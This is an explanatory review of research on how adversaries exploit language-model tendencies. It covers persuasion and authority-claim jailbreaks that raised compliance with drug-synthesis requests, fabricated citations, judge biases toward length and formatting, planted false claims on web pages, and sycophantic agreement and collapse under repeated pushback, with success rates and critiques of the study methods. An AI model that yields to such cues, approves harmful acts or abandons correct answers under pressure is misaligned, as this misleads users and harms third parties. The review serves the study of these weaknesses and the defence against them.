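# How adversaries exploit documented tendencies of language models

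## What does it mean to exploit a known tendency of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers have measured and documented regular patterns in the models' outputs. The models tend to defer to claims of authority and agree with the user, and when grading other people's work, they often favour long or neatly formatted answers. An adversary who knows of such a tendency can exploit it by deliberately triggering it to get a particular output.

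One experiment shows the basic technique. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models how to make various regulated drugs, which the models should refuse to explain. The question came from either a stranger or a famous chemist, and the prompts were otherwise identical. Over 18,000 conversations, the models complied with the stranger 25% of the time and with the chemist 35% of the time, though nothing in the conversation confirmed the chemist's identity. The effect was modest, and the models still refused the chemist in most conversations.

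### Terms

A *tendency* is a stable, measurable pattern in a model's outputs that appears across many inputs. Examples include deference to authority and *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or validating the user more than the evidence supports. The *cue* is the feature of the input that triggers the tendency, here the chemist's name. The stranger's version is the *matched control*, a prompt of similar length, tone and context that lacks the cue.

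Without a control, we could conclude little from the 35%, because many of those answers would have come anyway. Any added text might also disturb a model, whatever its content. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested this in a harmless setting. They took trivia questions that models answered correctly and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. A neutral factual note in the same format overturned at most 2.9% in the models on which they ran that check, so most of the effect came from the claim of verification.

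A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaking overlaps with exploiting a tendency, but many cases of each are not cases of the other. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism, one of which is persuasion, including appeals to authority. The chemist prompt is therefore a jailbreak whenever it works. The trivia note is not a jailbreak, because developers don't train models to refuse trivia.

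The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, as each study defines that result. Meincke and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, partial answers that held back key details, and full answers. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, gave 20 models multiple-choice hospital cases and counted how often a model picked an unsafe option. Without a safety reminder, models did so in 14.3% of runs under a neutral prompt and in 16.0% under an explicit order from a superior. The models, tasks and definition of failure differ from those in the chemist experiment, so the gaps of under two points here and ten points there don't show that authority works better on drug questions than on hospital ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many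 published comparisons of attack success rates fail for this sort of reason. A rate is most informative when compared with the control in the same study.

An *automated judge* is a language model used to score or compare answers, essays, papers or other models' outputs. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a model that takes one or more samples, along with instructions and criteria, and returns an evaluation. The evaluation is usually a score for one sample, a preference between two, or a ranking of more. Developers use such judges in benchmarks and training, and some peer review now uses them for assistance. Researchers also use them to study tendencies. Meincke and colleagues, for example, had a model rate the conversations in their study and checked its ratings against those of two people.

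A *bias catalogue* is any public list or body of studies that names a model's tendencies and the conditions that trigger them. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes five features that models may overvalue when they compare answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the paper gives a plain answer and a version rewritten to exaggerate that feature.

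### Where the tendencies come from

Developers usually build a chat model in at least three stages, described in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In instruction tuning, it learns from curated pairs of requests and good responses. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which people, or sometimes other models, mark one of two answers as better.

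Deference plausibly comes from the training text. People in books, forums and textbooks defer to experts, return favours and stick to what they've already said, and a program that learns to predict such writing learns those regularities too. Meincke and colleagues consider this the most plausible explanation, but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) provide some support for it in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found that models fresh from pre-training already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger described as almost always wrong.

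Human ratings can then push a model further towards agreement. The usual method has two steps. Developers first train a *reward model*, a second program that assigns each answer a number such that answers with higher numbers are the ones raters tend to prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high rewards, without letting it drift too far from where it began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. In the idealised case the adjusted model gives each answer a probability proportional to

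old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states something false and the original model agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting answer, and β is 1, the odds of agreement go up by a factor of about 2.7 and the model now agrees 54% of the time. Had it agreed only 1% of the time at the start, the same push would have taken it to just under 3%. So a modest tilt in the reward does the most damage where the model was already unsure. When training pushes only gently, the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones, and Shapira and colleagues found prompts in standard benchmarks where they do.

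The preference for polished answers seems to have a similar history. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 human comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, the raters chose it 65.5% of the time. That may be reasonable, since lists are often easier to read. But models can learn stronger preferences than people have. On pairs that the researchers built to differ mainly in flattery, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, while commercial models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Training can also exaggerate a preference for length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on a collection of human ratings, describes a reward model trained on ratings that favoured longer answers. The language model trained using that reward model wrote answers much longer than those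 in the reward model's training data.

Researchers still disagree about how much ratings contribute to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that it was largely present before preference training began, whereas Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that it more than doubled during that stage. Both teams tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, an open model, but they measured sycophancy differently.

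### Three positions an adversary can hold

What an adversary can do with a tendency depends on where they stand in relation to the model.

The most familiar adversary is the user who writes the prompt. This person sees every reply and can reword and try again. If each attempt succeeded independently at the average rates in the chemist experiment, the stranger's version would need four attempts on average and the chemist's version about three. That difference would matter little to a patient attacker. But success rates vary widely around those averages. Some models refuse some requests nearly every time, and in those cases a cue that gets the model to comply even occasionally could matter much more.

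The people harmed are usually not part of the conversation. In one of the hospital cases that Omar and colleagues constructed, a chart recommends repeat blood tests within a week, and someone asks the model not to arrange them, to save work. A patient who later fell ill would not have seen the prompt or the reply. The company running the model may have a record of both, but it would have to search for it.

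An adversary can also be a third party whose text the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page, a shared document or the output of a software tool. Kumar and Chopra give the example of an assistant that correctly states a museum's closing time, then runs a web search, finds a page that describes a different time as "verified", and changes its answer. This harms the user, who sees the final answer and perhaps a link, but not the correct answer the model would have given without the page.

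The third party usually gets no replies to learn from and no second try with the same reader, so the strength of a cue matters more than it does for a user who can keep asking. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), an experiment on a single model, a misleading note produced about 10 percentage points more errors when it was signed by a professor or the session's organiser instead of a fellow participant, and about 25 more when it also gave a false reason. Adding such cues takes little effort, but getting the text in front of the model may be harder. Kumar and Chopra's tests begin once the false claim is there, so their figures don't account for that difficulty.

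Another possible adversary is a contestant whose work an automated judge grades, such as a student submitting an essay, a researcher submitting a conference paper, or a company entering a model on a leaderboard. The contestant doesn't write the judge's instructions and often learns only the result. A small effect can be enough, because formatting can decide a close comparison. This harms rival contestants and anyone who relies on the ranking. Rivals typically see little beyond their own scores. An organiser who read every entry could notice the padding, but organisers tend to use automated judges because they can't read them all.

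### Attacks that work without a documented tendency

Two other kinds of attack are easy to confuse with these. In the first, the attacker runs a program that repeatedly changes a string of characters, often into gibberish, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to comply. Giarrusso and colleagues note that reviews of jailbreaking commonly separate such optimised attacks from prompts that people write by hand. The search needs computing power and either access to the model's internals or a great many queries, but it doesn't depend on anyone having discovered a tendency such as deference to chemists.

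The other kind of attack, which researchers call *indirect prompt injection*, hides instructions to the model in a document or web page that it will read on someone's behalf. It exploits the difficulty models have in separating text they should read from instructions they should follow. The false closing time contains no instructions. Kumar and Chopra point out that a model could ignore a document's request to override its instructions and still accept the document's false claims. The same distinction applies when a model grades answers. Al Masoud and colleagues list an attack that injects text to make the judge select the attacker's answer. A contestant who only writes a longer answer is not using injection.

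In a loose sense, a readiness to follow any instruction is itself a well-known tendency, and the categories do mix, since a hidden order can carry an official-looking signature. The distinction still matters in practice. A filter that checks for gibberish or for commands inside documents won't flag a confident sentence attributed to a professor, because honest people write sentences like that all the time.

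### One finding, two readers

A published list of language model biases can help attackers choose which tendencies to trigger and help users decide which outputs to trust less. From the list that Bharadwaj and colleagues published, a contestant can learn to add headings and bullet points, and a teacher who grades with an automated judge can learn to be wary of high scores for essays full of them. The teacher is *discounting*, or giving an output less weight because a known tendency may have produced it. The question is whether attackers or users benefit more from these findings.

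Attackers and ordinary users may not benefit equally from research on these tendencies. The attacker chooses the cue and so knows it is there, while the user of the museum assistant would have to open the page to find it. But attackers may not need the research. Meincke and colleagues describe the tactics they tested as universally known, and someone who wants to try a false credential can type one. An ordinary user has no comparably easy way to learn how much a famous name changes the answer, and is unlikely to run thousands of conversations to find out.

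## Do persuasion and claims of authority get models to comply with requests they should refuse?

Persuasion and false claims of authority get models to comply with some requests they should refuse. How much they help an attacker varies widely with the model, the request and the wording. The measured effect also depends on what researchers compare the persuasive prompt with, and several well-known results look different once that comparison is checked.

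### Forty techniques from social science

Most early research on jailbreaks looked for inputs that nobody would write in ordinary conversation, such as gibberish, ciphers or elaborate fictional scenes. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, tried ordinary persuasion instead. They compiled 40 techniques, grouped into 13 strategies, from research in psychology, marketing and communication. These include logical appeals, expert endorsement, compliments, favours, threats and lies. They then trained a language model to rewrite a bluntly worded harmful request using whichever technique they named.

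The researchers first tested 42 requests, three for each of 14 kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited. They rewrote each request 20 times with every technique, which made 33,600 prompts, and sent them to GPT-3.5, then one of the most widely used models. An automated judge scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 refused the requests when they were stated plainly. Logical appeals and endorsements from authorities were the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, and threats did poorly. The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical appeals worked well on requests for unlicensed legal advice but less well on political campaigning, and appeals to negative emotion showed the reverse pattern.

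The paper's main result comes from a second test, with 50 requests and five models. In each trial, the researchers tried the 40 techniques until one worked, and they allowed up to ten trials, or 400 prompts, per request. With Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they got a top-scoring answer to at least 92% of the requests. With Claude 1 and Claude 2, they had no successes in three trials.

An attacker with 400 attempts per request doesn't need a strong technique. If each attempt had succeeded independently just 0.63% of the time, 400 attempts per request would still have succeeded at least once on 92% of the requests. The best techniques clearly did better than that on GPT-3.5, but the 92% doesn't show how strongly any one cue affects a model's compliance. The study also had no matched control. The rewritten requests were longer than the blunt ones and often gave a respectable reason for asking,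 and either difference could have increased compliance.

Zeng and colleagues also suggested that more capable models might be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. After three trials, the success rate was 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50. All five models date from 2023 and their developers have since replaced them, so these results describe only that generation.

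### Seven principles, with controls

Meincke and colleagues, the team behind the chemist example, used matched controls in their 2026 experiment. They tested all seven principles of persuasion from a well-known book by one of the team, the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The models were GPT-5 mini (OpenAI), Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google), which are smaller models that write out some reasoning before they answer.

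The researchers chose the drugs from the US government's lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals. They sorted the candidates by pharmacological type and ran a small test of how often the models answered questions about each one. From each type, they took one substance that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor chemical.

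For each persuasion principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that didn't. They ran 500 conversations with each version for every combination of three models, six substances and seven principles, a total of 126,000. The models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive | Rise (points) |
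|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous chemist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has just answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has copied out notes for the model by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | The request contains a sign that the system will soon restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
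| Social proof | The prompt adds that students commonly look into the question | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | The asker is a sister, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and significantly in 19 of them, so the effect is not specific to one company's training. Some combinations showed a much larger increase than average. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the steroid question 6% of the time when the asker was a stranger and 66% when she was a sister.

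### How to read the rates

The 35% and 51% rates come from substances the researchers picked because the models sometimes complied with requests about them, so they don't measure how often these models help people make drugs in general. The choice is sensible in an experiment, since a rate stuck at 0% or 100% leaves little or no room for an effect. But it excludes requests that models always refuse, which presumably include the most dangerous ones.

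In *Call Me A Jerk*, the preprint that reported the pilot for the 2026 experiment, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) also tried their prompts on an older model, GPT-4o. In 10 of 49 pairings of a request with a persuasion principle, the model never complied, with or without persuasion. Persuasion might still help a little if a model refuses a request almost every time. In the 2026 experiment, it nearly doubled the odds of compliance overall. If it did the same for a request that a model complies with once in a thousand attempts, an attacker would still need about 500 attempts on average.

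The control prompts also matter more than the overall averages suggest. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was the question with no story around it, and the models answered it 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive prompts got answers less often than that. The famous chemist prompt got an answer 35% of the time, so on these averages an attacker would have done better just to ask. In that prompt's control, a woman the chemistry student has never seen before walks up and asks how to make a controlled drug. Making her a famous chemist helped, but the scene seems to have lowered compliance more than her authority raised it. The researchers didn't set out to make this comparison, and the averages may hide particular models or drugs for which the scene did help.

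Across the seven controls, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point spread is slightly wider than the effect of any principle, even though all the controls asked the same three models about the same six substances. The gap was larger in the pilot, where GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic, in 0.7% of conversations under the control for commitment and 99.9% under the control for liking, which opened with a compliment to the human race. Since incidental wording matters this much, a well-written appeal to liking might beat a clumsy appeal to unity. One prompt per principle is therefore not enough to rank the principles, and Meincke and colleagues warn readers not to do so.

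### What the commitment result measures

Commitment raised compliance the most, and its control is the least closely matched. In the persuasive version, the model answers a question about an easier, related substance before it gets the target question. The control has no earlier exchange. The persuasive version therefore adds a commitment, but it also makes the conversation longer, puts more chemistry before the target question, and includes an example of the model answering such a question.

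Examples in a prompt can raise compliance even when the model hasn't first committed to anything. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the opposite technique of opening with a larger request that the model refuses, cites earlier work in which models became more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained hundreds of sample exchanges, or when requests escalated gradually over several turns.

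In the reciprocity prompts, the user supplies instructions for a related substance before asking the target question. The model complied 24% of the time in the control and 31% in the persuasive version, compared with 83% when it had written the related answer itself. Related chemistry in the conversation evidently isn't enough to produce the higher rate, and it seems to matter that the model gave the earlier answer, although the prompts differ in other ways too. That would fit a habit of continuing an established pattern as well as it fits commitment. A control that attributed the earlier answer to a different assistant would help to separate the two explanations.

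The overall result holds either way. Without commitment, the average rise is about 12 points across the other six principles, compared with 16 across all seven.

### Whether a partial answer helps anyone

The researchers used a three-level scale because newer models often hedge. Partial answers named the chemicals but left out details, such as quantities or temperatures, that full answers gave. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes the 35.3% as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that the figure includes partial answers. A trained chemist might be able to fill the gaps in a partial answer, and might also have found the method in a library, but a beginner probably couldn't do either.

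Even the top level measures how specific an answer is, and a specific answer can be wrong. One reply printed in the 2025 preprint, about the harmless flavouring vanillin, wrongly lists caffeine as a possible starting material. That reply came from an older, weaker model, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors. Still, 51% compliance doesn't necessarily mean that 51% of conversations produced working instructions.

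Other teams define compliance differently. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) also uses three levels, but counts a reply that only gives hints as partial compliance. Zeng and colleagues counted only replies with the top score as successes, so the same reply could be a success in one paper and a failure in another.

According to Dolan, people checked the 2026 experiment's automated judge on a random sample of 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73. That is fairly strong agreement, but it leaves room for mistakes in individual ratings. Random mistakes would tend to obscure the gap between the two versions rather than create one. A bias towards the kind of reply that one version tends to produce would be more serious.

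### From 39 points to 16

The 2025 pilot found a much larger effect. GPT-4o mini complied with 33.3% of control prompts and 72.0% of persuasive ones, a rise of almost 39 points, compared with 16 points a year later. The drop might mean that models are becoming harder to persuade, and Knowledge at Wharton presents it as good news.

The experiments differ too much to support that conclusion. The pilot tested one small model that didn't reason before answering. In half of its conversations the user asked the model to call them a jerk, and in the other half the user asked about lidocaine, whereas the 2026 conversations all concerned regulated substances from the middle of the range. The pilot's automated judge gave a plain yes or no. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so the team had to make the cues in the prompts less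 conspicuous. The 16-point effect was therefore measured with prompts adapted to the newer models. The old prompts might have had a smaller effect or even lowered compliance.

Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the insult, which they call an easier request. Their pilot data don't support this. GPT-4o mini complied less often with the insult than with the drug request, with both the control and persuasive prompts, and persuasion raised compliance by about 39 percentage points for the insult and 38 for the drug.

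The results in between don't decline steadily either. When the team tested requests for three more insults and two more drugs on GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 points over 70,000 conversations. On GPT-4o, a larger model from the same year, it raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Those figures exclude 22 of the 49 pairings, in which the model either complied with every control prompt or never complied. With those included, the average rise would be less than six points. The smallest effect in the series therefore comes from a 2024 model, and persuasion had a larger effect on the three newer ones.

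The effect of persuasion may really be declining. The researchers noticed that the newer models' written reasoning sometimes included remarks about the tactic, such as "The user is trying to butter me up". Measuring a trend would require running the same prompts and requests on old and new models and scoring the replies the same way.

### Which claims of authority work

The measured effect of authority varies widely. In the hospital cases that Omar and colleagues tested, an explicit order from a superior added less than two percentage points. Invoking the famous chemist added ten points. In the pilot, GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine 5% of the time when the user claimed the backing of a man who knew nothing about AI, and 95% of the time when the claimed backer was a famous AI developer.

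Attackers can also cite documents that don't exist. In *The Dark Side of Trust*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) paired harmful requests with fabricated references to sources such as research papers, pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, Wikipedia articles, books, news reports and social media posts. Models complied more often when the reference was to a paper or a GitHub page than to a blog post or a news article.

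The most effective source also depended on the subject. For requests about malicious software, for example, GitHub tended to work better than research papers or Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues think this is because a model trained on a lot of GitHub text about malware will more readily continue a prompt that appears to draw on GitHub. They counted keywords for ten harmful subjects in public collections of text from six types of source, and found that some subjects were concentrated in particular sources. The counts are consistent with their explanation but don't establish it, since the researchers didn't train models on different mixtures of text to see whether the pattern changed.

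We also can't be sure that prestige made the difference. An invented paper comes with a title, authors and a journal, while an invented social media post may be a single line. In the example pair that Yang and colleagues print, the paper is presented as a comprehensive guide to the subject, while the post only mentions a news report. The paper may have worked better because it gave the model more to elaborate on. A fairer test would keep the title and the amount of detail the same and change only where the text supposedly appeared.

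The team then built an attack that chose the type of source to suit the subject. Within three attempts, it succeeded on 76% of requests with Llama 2, 45% with Llama 3, 83% with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5. They report that it beat Zeng and colleagues' persuasive rewrites on most models with far fewer attempts. The comparison may be uneven, because the team counted any reply that a safety classifier marked as harmful, while the figures they list for Zeng and colleagues match those in the original paper, which counted only replies with the highest harm score.

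A prompt can also create authority by giving the model a lower-status role. In simulated conversations described in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026), AI agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. An adversary who can set the model's role may therefore not need to claim any credentials.

### The same appeal on different models

Claude 1 and Claude 2 resisted prompts that worked on their competitors, so models differ in how susceptible they are to persuasion. They also differ in which appeals work on them. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) used a model without safety training to rewrite 520 harmful requests in seven ways, one for each of Cialdini's principles of persuasion, and sent the rewrites to six models that anyone can download.

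Authority was the most effective persuasion principle with Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least effective with Llama 3. Scarcity was most effective with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, and unity was most effective with DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity was least effective with every model except Llama 3. All six models received the same rewrites, so wording can't explain why the rankings differed.

For some of the models, the ranking may still reflect only small differences between the principles. The researchers ranked the principles by how much harmful information the replies contained, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3's replies to persuasive prompts averaged about 0.08, so the gap between its highest- and lowest-ranked principles may be small.

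Commitment came fifth or sixth out of seven with every model, although it had the largest effect in the 2026 experiment. The results probably differ because the experiments tested commitment in different ways. Each rewrite was a single message, so it could mention commitment but couldn't build on an earlier answer from the model.

The overall success rates need a correction too. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of its seven rewrites worked, but gave the plain version one attempt. If a plain request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in seven independent attempts is

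1 − (1 − p)⁷

Llama 3 complied with 20% of the plain requests, and at least one rewrite worked for 46% of them. By this formula, seven plain attempts could have succeeded on as many as 79%, so persuasion may have added nothing. The real figure for repeated attempts would probably be lower, because models refuse some requests every time. Phi-4's rate rose from 0.8% to 29%, while seven plain attempts would have reached about 5% at most, so the rewriting clearly had an effect. The same calculation suggests a real effect for Llama 2 and Gemma 3 but is inconclusive for Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1.

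### Human-like habits or plausible reasons

Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour *parahuman*, meaning that models act as if they had human motives, whether or not they have anything like a motive. They point to habits of deference in the training text and to human raters, who would strengthen those habits by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment measured whether the cues work and didn't test why.

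Several of the cues may work for a simpler reason, which is that they make a request look more likely to be legitimate. Developers train models to help with legitimate requests and refuse harmful ones, and a question about making a drug can be either. A chemist or a student whose course covers the subject has more ordinary reasons to ask it than a stranger who walks up to a student. A model that has learned which details tend to accompany innocent requests would comply more often with the chemist, even if it had no tendency to defer.

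Some of the results fit this explanation well. The control prompt with the highest compliance mentioned that university courses commonly discuss the synthesis. Praise and hand-copied notes had the smallest effects, and neither indicates why someone is asking. It would also fit if an obvious tactic backfired, because visible manipulation is a sign of bad intent. Several of the rewrites that Zeng and colleagues print also give an innocent purpose, such as research or public safety.

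Other results fit this explanation less well. A pending restart doesn't give anyone a better reason to want a drug recipe, but mentioning one raised compliance by nine points. Praise and hand-copied notes still raised it by seven points each. An AI developer also has no more use for lidocaine than anyone else, although a model could treat his assurance as a kind of permission.

Meincke and Shapiro offered more direct evidence in their interview with Dolan. They said that models were more likely to do something when told that a survey of people had recommended it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. If that holds up, it supports the explanation that models learned these habits from human writing, which contains far more appeals to what people do than to what AIs do. The pilot results point slightly the other way. GPT-4o mini insulted the user 90% of the time when told that 8% of other language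 models had agreed to do so, and 96% of the time when told that 92% had.

The rival explanation for commitment is that a model's next reply depends on all the text already in the conversation. Researchers have already debated this point over an experiment in which GPT-4o appeared to shift its opinions to fit its own earlier behaviour, as people often do. Critics attributed the results to "context window effects", meaning the influence of that earlier text. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics the human pattern, and presented new data against the critics' evidence. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because within a conversation a model's previous answer can affect its next one only through the earlier text. The useful question is which features of that text matter.

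Researchers could test the innocent-purpose explanation by separating status from relevance. They could attribute the same question to a famous chemist and an equally famous novelist, or to a sister and a hospital pharmacist whom the model's character has never met. Higher compliance for the chemist and the pharmacist would suggest that the cues work mainly by making a legitimate purpose more likely. The parahuman account would look stronger if compliance were just as high for the novelist and the sister.

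## How can a model's readiness to agree be used by an adversary?

An adversary can use a model's readiness to agree in at least three ways. They can get an endorsement to show other people, have the model write a false statement, or plant a claim in text that the model reads for someone else. In the previous section, flattery and an earlier commitment helped to get past a refusal. The uses in this section often don't trigger a refusal, because agreeing with a user or repeating a source is ordinary behaviour for a chat model.

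The evidence is less direct than for jailbreaks because none of the studies below simulates an adversary. They measure how models respond to users who are mistaken or want approval, or to a claim in a test question. The closest to an attack is an experiment in which a program argues with a model for up to 25 turns, but the program plays someone who sincerely believes what they are saying.

### Adopting a claim and abandoning an answer

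If a user writes that they believe Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model confirms it, the model has adopted a claim from its input. A model can also abandon a stated answer without receiving new information, as when it first answers Canberra but switches to Sydney after the user asks whether it is sure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which classifies forms of sycophancy, lists "explicit agreement" and "stance instability under pressure" separately.

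The two behaviours also seem to depend on different parts of the model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When the user stated an opinion, it entered the model's processing early and biased which answer the model retrieved. When the user only expressed doubt, a separate set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a revised one.

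An adversary can exploit a model's readiness to accept claims by putting one on a web page, but normally has to be in the conversation to exploit its readiness to back down when someone objects to an answer.

Flattery appears to be separate from both false and correct agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found patterns in models' internal activity that went with false agreement, correct agreement and praise of the user. Strengthening or weakening one pattern changed the matching behaviour and left the other two nearly the same. A developer who stops a model from agreeing with false claims, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, may therefore still have a model that flatters users.

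### How common agreement is

Most tests of sycophancy are about facts, but people also ask models whether their own behavior was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. Their 11,587 prompts included requests for everyday advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts. On average, the models approved 49% more often than humans did.

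The 49% figure is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. The gap was 48 points on the advice questions, models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases, and they approved of 47% of the harmful acts. Those three numbers average about 49. A ratio also can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the forum sided with the poster in 0% of cases. On this reading, models approved of about 87% of the actions in the advice questions, where people approved of 39%.

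The human rate on Reddit is zero because the study used only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The rates for advice and harmful acts also count only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly approved in roughly one in ten of all its replies. That is still high, given that the acts include putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

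Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced. In the benchmarks described below, 2026 models still agree often, though some do so much more than others.

### An endorsement to show to other people

Someone in a dispute with a business partner can describe it to a chatbot from their own side, ask who is right, and send the answer to an investor as a neutral opinion. If the first reply is critical, they can reword the story or try another model, then send only the reply they like, so the investor doesn't see the question or the other replies.

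A model's verdict on the same story can change with the user's apparent opinion. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) gave six models 500 Reddit posts with an added sentence that leaned towards or away from the verdict that the poster was in the wrong. On average, Mistral Large 3 gave that verdict about 3.3 times as often when the sentence leaned towards it as when it leaned away. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least responsive model on these posts, the ratio was about 1.3. An adversary could add such a sentence to make a verdict against a rival more likely.

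More confident wording generally had a larger effect. When the added sentence was a command, the ratio for Mistral rose from about 1.9 with hesitant wording to 4.4 with confident wording. Some of that effect may be obedience rather than agreement, because developers train models to follow commands. But on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from a view the user expressed with certainty. The models had to answer with a single word or letter, and they might be swayed less when they can write out their reasoning.

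It is unclear whether such an endorsement would convince anyone else. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either sided with them or didn't. Approval made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and the effect was about the same whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or an AI. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated the approving and critical replies about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the bias.

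If investors also failed to notice the sycophancy, they could mistake a one-sided endorsement for a fair one. But the participants were judging approval of themselves, which people have a reason to accept. An investor has less reason to accept approval of someone else, and the other partner has a strong reason to object. An experiment could test this use of sycophancy by showing the endorsement to people with no stake in the dispute and comparing its effect with that of the user's own account.

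### Wearing down a correct answer

When a model doesn't agree at first, the user can keep arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how long models resist. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of something false. After each reply, it wrote a new one-sentence challenge, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacious argument and plain disagreement. The conversation ended when the model under test gave in or reached 25 turns.

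One study used 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 requests for advice that relied on a stereotype. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn.

A second copy of Claude Sonnet 5 judged each reply on a scale from 0 (collapse) to 4 (firmly holding the correct position). A reply counted as a collapse only if it stated the false belief as generally true, in the model's own voice and without conditions. One person labelled 100 turns without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 88% of them.

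| Model | False facts: wrong at turn 1 | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | False facts: collapsed by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
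| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 57% | 90% | 17% | 44% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 37% | 57% | 88% | 25% | 62% |

The collapse rates include questions the model got wrong before anyone objected. This matters little for the four commercial models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most resistant of them, began with the correct position on 98 of the false-fact questions and abandoned it on 63. It matters more for the small Olmo models, which also saw only the ten most recent turns. The benchmark included a seventh model, a version of Olmo without chat training, but it often repeated the same reply whatever the user wrote, so its results are weak evidence about resistance.

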